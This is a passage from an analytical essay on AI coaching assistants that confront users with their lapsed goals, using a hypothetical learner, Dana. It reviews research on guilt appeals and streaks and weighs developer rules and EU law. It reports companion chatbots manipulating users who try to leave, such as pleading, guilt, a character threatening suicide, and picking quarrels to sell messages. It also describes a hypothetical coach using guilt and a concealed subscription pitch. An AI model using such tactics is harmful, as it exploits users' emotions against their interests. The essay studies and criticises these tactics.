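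The second coach is Beebo, the cartoon bee in the Bloom app. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the four-week trial. The number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled both with and without the language model. People with the coach enjoyed exercise more, had a broader idea of what counts as activity, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal.

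The last two changes could be seen as trivialisation. Someone who decides that gardening counts, and that a missed run doesn't matter, has closed the gap between her goal and her behaviour without running. But people with the coach were no less active, and they completed slightly more of what they planned. Jörke and colleagues think such changes of outlook may help people keep going later, but a four-week study couldn't show that.

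The trial wasn't designed to establish differences between the versions. With 54 people in two groups, it was likely to detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a useful benefit or a real harm. The result is some reassurance that a gentle coach needn't leave people idle, but the trial had no blunter coach for comparison, so it isn't evidence that gentleness works better. People also spent more than five times as long in the app when it had the coach, with no clear gain in exercise. A company that makes money from users' attention might still count the extra time as a success. The researchers list attachment and overreliance among the risks.

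### Who interprets the record?

Even a gentle coach chooses which facts to bring up and how to describe them. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines this in six apps for journaling or talking through feelings: Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper. The apps range from Day One, which offers templates and leaves writers to interpret their own entries, to Mindsera, which automatically summarises the writer's state of mind, for example as 25% stress and 75% frustration. Mindsera and Rosebud don't show how they arrive at their feedback, so a user who disagrees can't check where it went wrong.

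Kim and colleagues propose five principles for such apps:

- The user should be the one who starts the reflection and supplies its meaning.
- The amount of guidance should vary with her state of mind and how much help she wants.
- The app should leave room for several interpretations.
- It should show how it reached its own.
- It should help her connect her present with her past and with her values over time.

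The first and last principles are in tension. An assistant that never speaks first can't tell Dana about a pattern she has missed, and some of the 20 app users surveyed valued that kind of help. One described the "aha moment" of noticing a pattern that wasn't serving them. Yet 16 of the 20 wanted to start the reflection themselves always or mostly, and 13 disagreed that an entry reworded by AI would still reflect their own thoughts. Fifteen found AI that expanded their entries with prompts very helpful, compared with 10 for AI that condensed them into summaries. This suggests that an assistant may show people a pattern if it doesn't also tell them what the pattern means.

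The survey also asked what an app should do after misreading an entry. Eleven people wanted to be able to correct it easily, six wanted an apology and the choice of whether to update it, and nobody chose a follow-up question. The survey covered only 20 people, and each could pick only one answer, but the result suggests that designers shouldn't assume a question is always the polite option, since someone who has just been misunderstood may not want to answer questions about it.

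### When the contradiction isn't there

The assistant will often be wrong because the goal and the choice only appear to conflict. Suppose again that Dana's course needs another 120 hours and twelve weeks are left. A month off leaves eight weeks, so she would have to study 15 hours a week instead of ten. That is hard, but she could still finish by June, and she may have a quiet May to do it in. Two goals can also seem to conflict when one serves the other. If Dana wants to study and also to sleep more, an early night may make the next evening's study possible.

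Dana's circumstances may also have changed. The college may have moved the exam to September, or her son may be ill. In either case, the January message is still accurate and she still wants to qualify, but studying four evenings a week no longer makes sense. An assistant that compares her choice with the old plan will mistake her adjustment for a contradiction.

The record may also be incomplete, and the gaps usually count against the user because goal-tracking software tends to treat unlogged work as not done. Dana might read her textbook on the bus, where nothing records it. She might have told her sister in February that she was moving the date, but not thought to tell an app. Some "goals" in the record were never hers, such as a plan she drafted for a friend or a goal the assistant inferred from an email.

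False alarms can outnumber real contradictions even if the assistant is fairly accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 choices it examines conflict with a goal the user still holds. The assistant catches nine of them and wrongly flags 18 (20%) of the other 90, so two-thirds of the 27 contradictions it reports don't exist. If it wrongly flags only 5% of those 90, it reports 13 or 14 contradictions, and about a third are still wrong. The assistant can raise the share it gets right by speaking up only when the stakes are high and the evidence is recent. It should also word the message so that a mistake does little harm.

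### Three replies to Dana

Dana has asked for her month off, and the assistant has cleared it. It might then add one of these:

- "Where does that leave the course, do you think?"
- "On 9 January you wrote that you wanted to finish by June. By my count you have about 120 hours left, so with a month off that's 15 a week instead of ten. I only see what you log here, so tell me if that's out of date."
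- "You say you want to be a nurse, but you keep choosing not to study."

The question makes the fewest assumptions. It leaves open whether she still wants to qualify, whether June matters and whether the month off is a mistake, and she can answer that she is thinking of leaving. It does assume that she has the time and patience to think about it now. If she doesn't know how many hours are left, the question won't give her that number, which she may need more than a sympathetic listener. A question can also be an indirect accusation. "How does that fit with finishing by June?" sounds open but implies that only one answer is acceptable.

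Dana can check the observation and correct it. It assumes that the January sentence was a real goal, that the estimate of 120 hours is about right and that these are the facts that matter. A precise date and calculation can make an uncertain estimate look like a finding, particularly to someone who is tired and inclined to trust software. The figure of fifteen hours a week might also discourage her from a course she could have finished in the autumn. The assistant could reduce that risk by adding that she can move the date.

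The accusation assumes that she still wants to be a nurse, that the record is complete, and that she missed her evenings by choice. It also judges her character from those evenings. If any of this is wrong, she has to defend herself against software. Even if it is all correct, she may decide, as Bosone's participants did, that the change was unnecessary. Some people may like a coach to talk to them this way, and they can ask for it. For everyone else, the observation gives the same information without insulting them.

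It seems best for the assistant to make the observation when Dana lacks a fact that bears on her choice, and to ask the question when it doesn't know what she wants. It shouldn't do both in one message, because the figures would suggest an answer before she gave her own. If she has already explained her choice, or said in February that June no longer matters, the assistant should do neither.

### When the goal or the lapse may be a symptom

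Some users have goals that are themselves dangerous. Someone with an eating disorder may tell an assistant that she wants to stay under 900 calories a day, and mean it. If she then eats dinner with her family, pointing out the contradiction pressures her to keep restricting just as she was starting to resist the illness. Asking "Where does that leave your target?" is hardly safer, since it also implies that the target is worth keeping. An accurate observation with its source could be worst, because the assistant would be counting her calories for her. Accuracy and a gentle tone don't help here. The assistant has to recognize that it shouldn't support this goal, stop tracking it, and encourage her to talk to a doctor or someone she trusts.

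Depression makes lapses hard to interpret. Its symptoms include exhaustion, poor concentration and loss of interest in things a person used to care about, and any of these could keep Dana from studying in the evenings. If she is depressed, "I don't want to be a nurse any more" might reflect her illness more than her view of nursing, and she may feel differently when she recovers. But an assistant shouldn't assume this, because it can't diagnose depression from her calendar. It can suggest pausing the goal instead of deleting it, which loses nothing if she meant what she said.

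Feelings of worthlessness and excessive guilt are also symptoms of depression. A user who has them may treat a list of missed evenings as proof of what she already believes about herself, and may hear even a neutral question as criticism. But saying nothing may not be kind either, since the people in Kim's survey wanted more structured guidance when they felt sad or anxious. A better message would ask how she is, suggest something small enough to manage, and leave the calculation about June for another week. If she says she feels hopeless or thinks about harming herself, the conversation should no longer be about studying.

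Most users who are ill will never tell the assistant, so it usually won't know who they are and has to choose its ordinary wording with them in mind. A message that is gentler than necessary does little harm to a healthy user, who can ask for a blunter one. Someone who is ill may be unable to dismiss a harsh message and may also be the least likely to complain about it.

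## When does an appeal to guilt become pressure?

Even a user who is well may find a harsh message hard to dismiss when it is partly true. In its guilt appeal, the AI asked Dana whether she was really going to let herself down after all the work that went into her plan. The question doesn't help her judge whether she can still pass in June, so it can change her mind only by making her feel bad about asking for the month off.

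### Guilt, shame and where they start

Psychologists usually distinguish guilt, which is about something a person did, such as skipping Tuesday's session, from shame, which is about the kind of person they are. This matters to a coach because someone can make up for a skipped session the next day but can't stop being a lazy person that quickly. A coach's wording can easily slide from guilt to shame. "You missed Tuesday" is about an act, "you let yourself down" is partly about the person, and "you never finish anything" is entirely about the person. In a 2013 experiment by Boudewyns and colleagues, people felt more manipulated by an appeal to shame than by one that aroused only guilt.

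Guilt can also start with the person herself or with someone else. *The Functions of Guilt* (Ent and Baumeister, 2016) describes it as an unpleasant but useful emotion that leads people to repair relationships and learn from mistakes. The paper lists failures of self-control among its causes, so Dana may feel guilty about Tuesday's session before any software mentions it. How guilty she feels will usually depend partly on how much she thinks the session mattered. If someone else provokes the guilt, its strength and timing depend partly on what that person wants from her. *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000), a research review, calls guilt "naturally suited to exploitation" because it moves people to act and because those who matter to us can arouse it.

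### How well guilt persuades

People who already feel guilty are more likely to agree to a request. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combined 47 results and found an average correlation of 0.26 between guilt and compliance. In a typical experiment of this kind, people do some harm, or think they have, and feel guilty without being told to. Someone then asks them for a favour.

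Messages that try to create the guilt are less effective. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies of 7,512 people that compared guilt appeals with neutral messages. The average effect was g = 0.19 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.28), where g is nearly the same measure as d. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, a little over half the figure for the foot-in-the-door technique. The average somewhat overstates persuasion because it includes feeling guilty as an outcome. For behaviour alone, the effect was 0.16.

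Blame seems to weaken these appeals. Messages that held the reader responsible had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for messages that only described the harm, but the gap was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance after the researchers accounted for other differences between the studies. Messages that suggested a way to make amends did better than those that didn't (0.22 against −0.20), but only three studies used messages without such a suggestion. The one study that measured effects more than a week later found practically none. The guilt appeal to Dana blames her, offers no way to make amends except withdrawing her request, and would have to keep working until June.

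The evidence on health goals conflicts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* found a very large correlation of 0.49 across eight studies, while Peng and colleagues found an effect of about zero in two studies. They object that the earlier analysis included some messages that weren't meant to cause guilt. Neither figure shows whether guilt keeps anyone exercising for months. Much of the other research tests appeals to help someone or something else (11 of Peng's 26 studies concerned the environment), whereas missing a run doesn't harm anyone else.

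Making people feel guiltier doesn't reliably persuade more of them. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) found that stronger appeals produced more guilt (r = 0.29), but the amount of guilt was unrelated to the appeals' effect on attitudes and intentions. The appeals also made people angry (r = 0.24 across eight studies). In a 1995 experiment with 60 working mothers, reported in *Guilt Appeals in Advertising*, Coulter and Pinto found that strong appeals caused less guilt than moderate ones, and that anger helped to explain what the women thought of the adverts. The pooled results from the 2021 paper support the finding about anger but don't suggest that strong appeals generally cause less guilt.

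The effect of a guilt appeal also depends on who makes it. Turner, Mabry-Flynn and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of guilt-appeal intensity on persuasive and emotional outcomes*, found that strong guilt appeals did worse than moderate ones when the sponsor was commercial, whereas a non-profit's appeals became more persuasive as they got stronger. If this holds for coaching, the same reproach might work while Dana thinks the assistant is on her side and fail once she remembers that a company sells it. The company would then have a reason to hide its commercial interest.

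### Streaks

Software can provoke guilt without sending a reproachful message. A streak counter shows how many days in a row a user has done something, and resets to zero when she misses one. Someone who practises Spanish for 59 days and misses the sixtieth has practised on 98% of days, but her counter shows zero, which is lower than the count for someone who started this morning. If the counter instead showed her practice days out of the last 30, it would fall only from 30 to 29.

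Silverman and Barasch (2023), in *On or Off Track*, studied how highlighting streaks in apps affects whether people continue. They ran seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants, according to INSEAD Knowledge. One used data from a university fitness programme and the others simulated apps for exercise, languages and games. People were much more likely to continue when the app highlighted an unbroken streak than when it highlighted a broken one, even if they had done the same things. The difference was larger when people blamed themselves for the break and smaller when they could repair the streak.

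The self-blame could reflect guilt, but it could also reflect plain discouragement. The comparison doesn't show whether people with a streak eventually do better than people whose app never counts one. According to the University of Delaware, Silverman suggests that apps avoid dwelling on broken streaks and offer other ways to keep a streak going. Offering a free repair is kind to the user, but a company that charges for one is making money from a loss that its own counter created.

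### Can an assistant be disappointed, or be owed anything?

"I'm disappointed that you missed Tuesday" is false if the assistant has no feelings. Nobody has established that language models have them, so even a company that thinks they might has no good grounds for this particular claim, especially if it wrote the sentence in advance and sends it to everyone who misses a session. The sentence could be true in a weaker sense if the system had predicted that Dana would study and she didn't. But people don't feel guilty about making a forecast wrong, so the sentence makes Dana feel guilty only if she takes it to mean more than that.

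Dana may feel that she has upset someone even though she knows she hasn't, much as people in the 1990s were polite to computers while denying that computers deserved it. A designer who made the coach claim to have feelings for that effect can't also defend the claim by saying that everyone takes it as a figure of speech. "You planned four evenings and studied on one" gives Dana the same information without claiming any feelings.

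Other messages suggest that the user owes the assistant something. "After all the work that went into your plan" copies the way people often try to make each other feel guilty, by listing what they have given up for the other person. But we usually owe things to those we could wrong by withholding them. Dana would wrong a study partner who crossed town to meet her if she didn't show up. The assistant made no such sacrifice, and the company may already have charged her for the plan. Some philosophers think AI systems may have interests that count morally. That might give Dana a reason not to be cruel to an assistant, but it wouldn't give her a reason to study nursing.

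Suppose Dana had told the assistant, "I promise." Someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, and the assistant is supposed to be working for Dana, so it should release her as soon as she asks for her evenings back. Even if promises to an assistant could be binding, this one wouldn't oblige her to continue. She may still owe the company money, or owe something to other people who have rearranged their lives around her studying.

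### Saying goodbye to a companion

The most detailed evidence on chatbots' appeals to guilt comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three datasets, 11.5% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was above half among some of the longest conversations. A company can tell from a farewell exactly when a user is about to leave.

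The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies from each. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote four messages in the manner of an ordinary user, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the app's reply. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to about 31%.

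The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21% implied that leaving would hurt the companion, 20% pressed the user to answer a question, 16% hinted that the user would miss something, 13% used language of physical restraint and 3% ignored the goodbye. These shares add up to 107%, so some replies seem to have been counted in more than one category. The first two categories come closest to appeals to guilt, though none is labeled that way. At most 21% of goodbyes on the five commercial apps received a reply that used either of these two tactics.

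The audit doesn't show that the companies planned this. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of those characters may have been written to be clingy. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from developers' instructions or from training. But a company that knows about the replies and leaves them in place is choosing to keep them.

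To test the effects, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a GPT-4 companion, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a two-line exchange on an invented app and rated how strongly they intended to stop using it. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

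| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Companion says it exists solely for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

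All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times as much engagement, comes from the hint. It is so large partly because people who got the neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. The two replies closest to guilt kept people for about 26 extra seconds and drew less than one extra message.

Guilt doesn't seem to have kept people talking. Participants rated how guilty, angry and curious they had felt and how much they expected to enjoy continuing. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies, and curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, but guilt explained none of the increases. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, so much of the measured engagement was people trying to leave. Of those who had been told that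 Jessie existed solely for them, 54% answered politely and 21% pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The experiment didn't test the guilt-like replies, whose effect may depend more on how well people know the companion.

The neediest replies sharply raised people's intention to quit. "You're leaving already?" had no detectable effect on that intention, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. Blatant guilt may therefore drive customers away, while a milder version may keep them a little longer without visibly hurting the company. These results come from people rating an imaginary app, and nobody has followed real users to see who leaves. Recognising the tactic may not protect people much, since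 *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users who identified manipulative design said it still influenced them.

### Longer relationships

Guilt usually depends on caring about someone, so fifteen minutes with a stranger is a poor test of it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with an AI, and 13 of them also shared extracts from their chats. One woman said her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another decided to delete Replika after an exam, and its farewell made her "second-guess everything". A character on Character.ai threatened to kill itself when a third woman tried to end their relationship.

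One of their examples comes close to coaching. A man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he asked what was worrying it. He had brought up a problem of his own and ended up attending to the chatbot's supposed worry.

The sample is small, and Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants because those people had posted publicly about their relationships, so the interviews can't show how common this guilt is. They do show that some people come to feel responsible for a chatbot's feelings. Participants in the 15-minute experiment had little chance to develop that sense of responsibility.

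Results from companion apps apply to coaching only in part. Dana didn't come to her assistant for companionship, and the farewell experiments measured whether people kept chatting, not whether they did anything useful afterwards. A coach also has more to reproach Dana with, because she said she would study four evenings a week. After months of conversation, guilt might affect her more than it affected Jessie's visitors. But the politeness and the dislike of neediness both appeared so quickly that they probably carry over to coaching. To test this directly, researchers could send some users a reproachful message after a missed session and others a plain one, then record what each group did over several months and how many stopped using the coach.

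### When guilt pays

Chen and Hiniker also describe a companion that picked quarrels with its user and then blocked her, so she had to win it back. The arguments used up her free messages, and the company earned money when she paid for more to repair a relationship that its own product had damaged.

Goal apps usually have a more respectable business model. In an article by the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), Barasch calls streaks a "win-win" because they help people do what they want to do and bring them back to the app, and "that engagement means money for the business". This is true as long as the users who come back also make progress. But someone learning Spanish can save a daily streak with a two-minute exercise just before midnight, and the company records another active day even though her Spanish has hardly improved.

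Subscriptions can further separate what benefits the company from what benefits the user. Suppose, with invented figures, that a guilt message persuades 100 users who were about to cancel a $15-a-month coach to stay for one more month, but only ten of them start studying again. The company gains $1,500, of which $1,350 comes from the 90 people who got nothing for it. Suppose the message also angers 20 other users, who leave at once instead of staying for another four months. That costs the company $1,200, leaving it $300 ahead. If the company measures only revenue or retention, it will count the message as a success, and would do so even if none of the 100 had started studying again.

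Guilt messages also tend to get replies, such as apologies, excuses and complaints. Each reply makes the conversation longer, so a company that rewards its model for length may train it to use guilt even if no one decided that it should.

### The case for a strict coach

Some people want a coach to be hard on them. A user might tell her assistant, "Be strict with me. I ignore nice messages." She may remember that a blunt running partner got her out of bed when a kind one didn't. An assistant that met every lapse with sympathy would be ignoring her request. No published trial seems to have tested strict AI coaches with people who chose one, so her own experience may be better evidence than the meta-analyses, which mostly cover people who never asked to be made to feel guilty.

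There is also a moral argument that guilt is a fitting response to breaking a promise for no good reason, and that a friend who talked someone out of that guilt wouldn't be doing them a favour. The argument is most convincing for promises to other people. Suppose Dana's mother looks after her grandson on Tuesdays so that Dana can study, and Dana has spent the last three Tuesdays watching television. Her mother has a fair complaint, and Dana probably ought to feel a little guilty.

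Dana could put things right by apologising, admitting that she isn't studying, or giving her mother the evening back. An assistant that mentions her mother only to get her back to the textbook leaves her one option, which is to study. Even when guilt is deserved, an appeal to it can become pressure, roughly when it is set up so that the person can stop feeling guilty only by doing what the sender wants.

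It is less clear that a resolution to oneself can be broken in the same sense. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone bound only to himself isn't bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. If Dana thinks it over and gives up on June, she has released herself and has nothing to feel guilty about. If she still means to study but doesn't on Tuesday, she hasn't released herself, and many people would feel guilty in her place. Even then, annoyance would fit at least as well, because she has wronged nobody else. A coach can point out that she missed a session she meant to do, but telling her that she betrayed herself makes missing it sound like a moral failure.

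An appeal to guilt is least justified when the assistant prompted the commitment. Suppose it asked Dana to set aside twenty minutes to study on Tuesday, and she said "fine" mainly to get the rest of her calendar cleared. If she then skips the session, "You gave me your word" refers to a promise she made only because the assistant asked for one. The assistant could ask for a small promise every morning and reproach her for breaking it most evenings. Dana's reason to study on Tuesday is that she wants the qualification, and she wanted it before she said yes.

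An assistant can be strict without using much guilt. "You said seven o'clock. It's half past. Open the book" is blunt, but it mentions only what Dana planned and what she can do now, and it claims no hurt feelings. If she wants something harsher, she can choose the wording herself. After a few weeks, the assistant should check in an ordinary tone whether the strictness is still helping. It should also drop the strict tone as soon as she asks to pause the goal, end it or cancel her subscription, because she asked it to be strict only about studying.

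## What do developers' rules, coaching standards and the law say?

If Dana asks for a strict coach in January and a gentle one in March, she has given her assistant conflicting instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave that covers cases like this. Professional coaches have their own standards, and European and American laws address some of the same issues. None of these rules is meant mainly for software that quotes people's goals back to them, so applying them to Dana takes some guesswork.

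### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public account of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI released the current version on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the spec.

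thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the passage that bears most directly on Dana. The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, or help her see that a harder choice serves her deeper commitments. But it shouldn't treat its forecast of what she will eventually want as "a decision the user has already made". So the assistant may mention June, but it may not keep her evenings blocked because it expects her to be grateful later.

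OpenAI also covers goals and preferences that a user mentioned earlier. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a priority the user once stated, such as predictable hours, if it makes this clear and lets the user correct it. A reminder that quotes Dana's January message meets both conditions if she can reply that it is out of date, but ranking her options by an old goal without telling her would not.

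In another example, a user has told ChatGPT not to let her order sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask one question and then place the order if she confirms the exception. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask at all. Mowshowitz objects that users should be able to bind themselves more tightly, at least by making an override a nuisance. That seems reasonable for someone who has asked for it. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and the cake may be one of them, since a mistake either way would do little harm. Dana's request is harder because she might lose a qualification or spend months on one she no longer wants.

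OpenAI's rules about money are less complete. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) bars its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In the spec's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should tell him that the free plan may be enough. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) repeats that the company aims to benefit users rather than to maximise revenue or time spent in the app.

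Other companies that build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In another example from the 2025 edition, a shop's chatbot may steer a customer who asks about a competitor back to the shop's own goods. So a coaching company could probably have an OpenAI model promote its $15 plan. But OpenAI promises not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation in any use of its models, and Mowshowitz reports that this commitment is unchanged in the new version. A sales script tested on thousands of users might count as scaled manipulation, though the company could argue that it was ordinary marketing.

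### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. It is 84 pages long and addressed mainly to Claude, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. Anthropic explains in *Claude's Constitution* that it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, which makes it harder to predict what Claude should do in a given case.

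Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about manipulation. It says Claude shouldn't influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This resembles the disclosure rule that a deliberate guilt appeal can pass, but Anthropic's standard is stricter because it also requires the appeal to be accurate and relevant.

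Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because it does them good, as they would to a friend who cares about them, and not out of compulsion. It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict and adapt it, but they may not have it manipulate users against their interests, for instance through false urgency or threats.

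### The four tactics under these rules

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names the four tactics, so most of these verdicts are inferences. The plain reminder has the clearest support, because OpenAI's job example comes close to explicitly permitting it and nothing in Anthropic's rules on manipulation counts against an accurate reminder that leaves the decision to the user. Both companies leave the number of reminders to judgment.

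Neither document seems to rule out asking for a small commitment first. Ten minutes of study as an openly described step towards June should be acceptable under both. It is harder to justify the sequence of requests that ended with asking Dana for access to her email and a subscription. OpenAI asks models that act for a user to agree with the user in advance on the limits of a task, including what they may spend and what data they need, and to keep their access to a minimum. The 2025 edition also required a time limit, after which the model had to stop until the user confirmed new limits. OpenAI wrote these rules for tasks such as booking a trip, but they would also suit a coach that asks to read someone's email. For Anthropic, the main problem would probably be that the assistant hid the sale until Dana had agreed to other things.

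OpenAI directly allows a model to point out a contradiction. Under the 2025 edition of its rules, a model may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision. That covers telling Dana that a month off would mean studying 15 hours a week. Telling her "You keep choosing not to study" would not be polite, though a user could ask for that tone. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026, arguing that style should follow each user's preferences. Anthropic also lets users ask for harsh feedback.

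Anthropic's accuracy requirement seems to exclude guilt appeals such as "After all the work that went into your plan", because the assistant made no sacrifice. A remark about Dana's mother giving up her Tuesdays is harder to exclude, because it could be both accurate and relevant.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule against fostering emotional reliance and isolation, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The rule applies more clearly to a companion that pleads with a user not to leave than to a coach that scolds one for missing a session. In March 2026, OpenAI also adjusted one of its models to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the hint that kept people talking longest in the farewell study.

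### Coaching standards

The International Coaching Federation, a professional body that accredits human coaches, published standards for AI coaching in November 2024. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Coaching Framework and Standard* (2024), dates from June of that year. The federation's *ICF AI Reports Framework Standards* (2024) takes many of its headings from the skills the federation expects of human coaches, such as agreeing on the terms of the work, building trust, listening, and helping the client grow. It adds sections on testing and technical matters.

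The federation's competencies for human coaches include supporting the client's autonomy in designing goals, actions and methods of accountability. If an AI coach has to meet the same standard, Dana should decide her goal and whether and how anyone checks on her. An assistant that chose Tuesday, the twenty minutes and the follow-up message would have left her little to decide. Applying the standard to AI is an inference, since these rules are for human coaches.

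When an employer pays for human coaching, the federation expects the coach to agree on the overall plan and goals with both the client and the employer. Dana's employer could therefore legitimately have a say in her goals, as long as she knew about it and agreed.

The federation's code of ethics, revised in 2025, requires coaches to be clear about fees and confidentiality, to manage conflicts of interest openly, and to respect a client's right to end the coaching. A subscription pitch disguised as a free exercise would be hard to reconcile with these duties. But the code binds only the federation's members and credential holders, so a software company can ignore it unless a customer insists.

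### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulative system since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission explains how it interprets the bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It approved a draft that February, and the final text is dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines are non-binding, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, so courts could read the Act differently.

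Article 5(1)(a) applies only when all of the following are present:

- **A technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, include manipulation that people notice but can't resist.
- **A material distortion of behaviour.** Changing behaviour in this way can be either the aim of the system or its effect, so a company can break the rule without intending to.
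- **An impaired decision.** The technique appreciably reduces someone's ability to make an informed decision, and she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to her, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. A truthful message could therefore break this rule if it exploited a vulnerability such as a long-term mental illness. The Commission doesn't count ordinary loneliness as a specific social situation, and presumably wouldn't count one bad night either.

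Two of the Commission's examples are close to coaching. In one, a chatbot meant to promote a healthy lifestyle exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban covers this system if someone could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result, even if its maker intended no harm. In the other, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission thinks this is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

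The smoking example shows how much the bans depend on harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes both bans as meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Yet the Commission would allow even subliminal influence if it does people enough good. Susser and colleagues would still object, because they think hidden influence can wrong people even when it benefits them.

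### Is the paid plan illegal under the Act?

The assistant arguably used a purposefully manipulative technique when it tried to sell Dana the $15 plan, because the company designed the sequence and hid where it led.

The remaining elements are harder to prove. The assistant told Dana the price when it offered the plan, and she declined, so her ability to decide about the plan may not have been appreciably impaired. Her refusal doesn't clear the company, because the sequence could still have distorted other users' decisions. Dana also granted access to her email, which she might have refused to do if she had known about the sale.

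The case most likely fails because the harm is too small. A year of the plan would cost $180, and she could cancel earlier. An unwanted subscription is much less serious than a heart attack. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Losing $180 could still be serious for someone who can't pay her rent, and a regulator might try adding up small losses across a million users.

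Most coaching pressure would probably fall below the threshold for the same reason. A guilt appeal typically leads to an unpleasant evening or a few hours of unwanted study. An assistant that holds a user with an eating disorder to 900 calories a day is different, because the physical danger is obvious and her illness may count as a disability. Pressure that keeps someone on the wrong course for a year could also do serious harm, but it would be hard to show that the assistant caused her to stay.

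### Consumer law

Consumer law fits the paid plan better because it doesn't require significant harm. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, businesses may not mislead customers, conceal important information or use undue influence in ways likely to change what an average consumer decides. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless they buy, which is an appeal to guilt. That wording doesn't cover a companion app's claim that it exists only for the user, but a regulator could argue that using the claim to stop someone cancelling is undue influence.

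The directive covers decisions about buying and using products. The Commission's 2021 guidance includes decisions to keep using a service, such as continuing to scroll through a feed. The directive therefore covers a message that pressures Dana to stay subscribed. It less clearly covers one that pressures her to study on Tuesday, unless studying means spending time in the company's app.

Other EU rules would limit what the company could gain from the sale. When someone orders online, the business has to make her explicitly acknowledge that she is agreeing to pay, or the contract doesn't bind her. Answering "Yes" to "Start today?" might not be enough. She would usually also have 14 days to withdraw. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interface design only on online platforms that make users' content public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it normally doesn't cover a private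 conversation with a coach.

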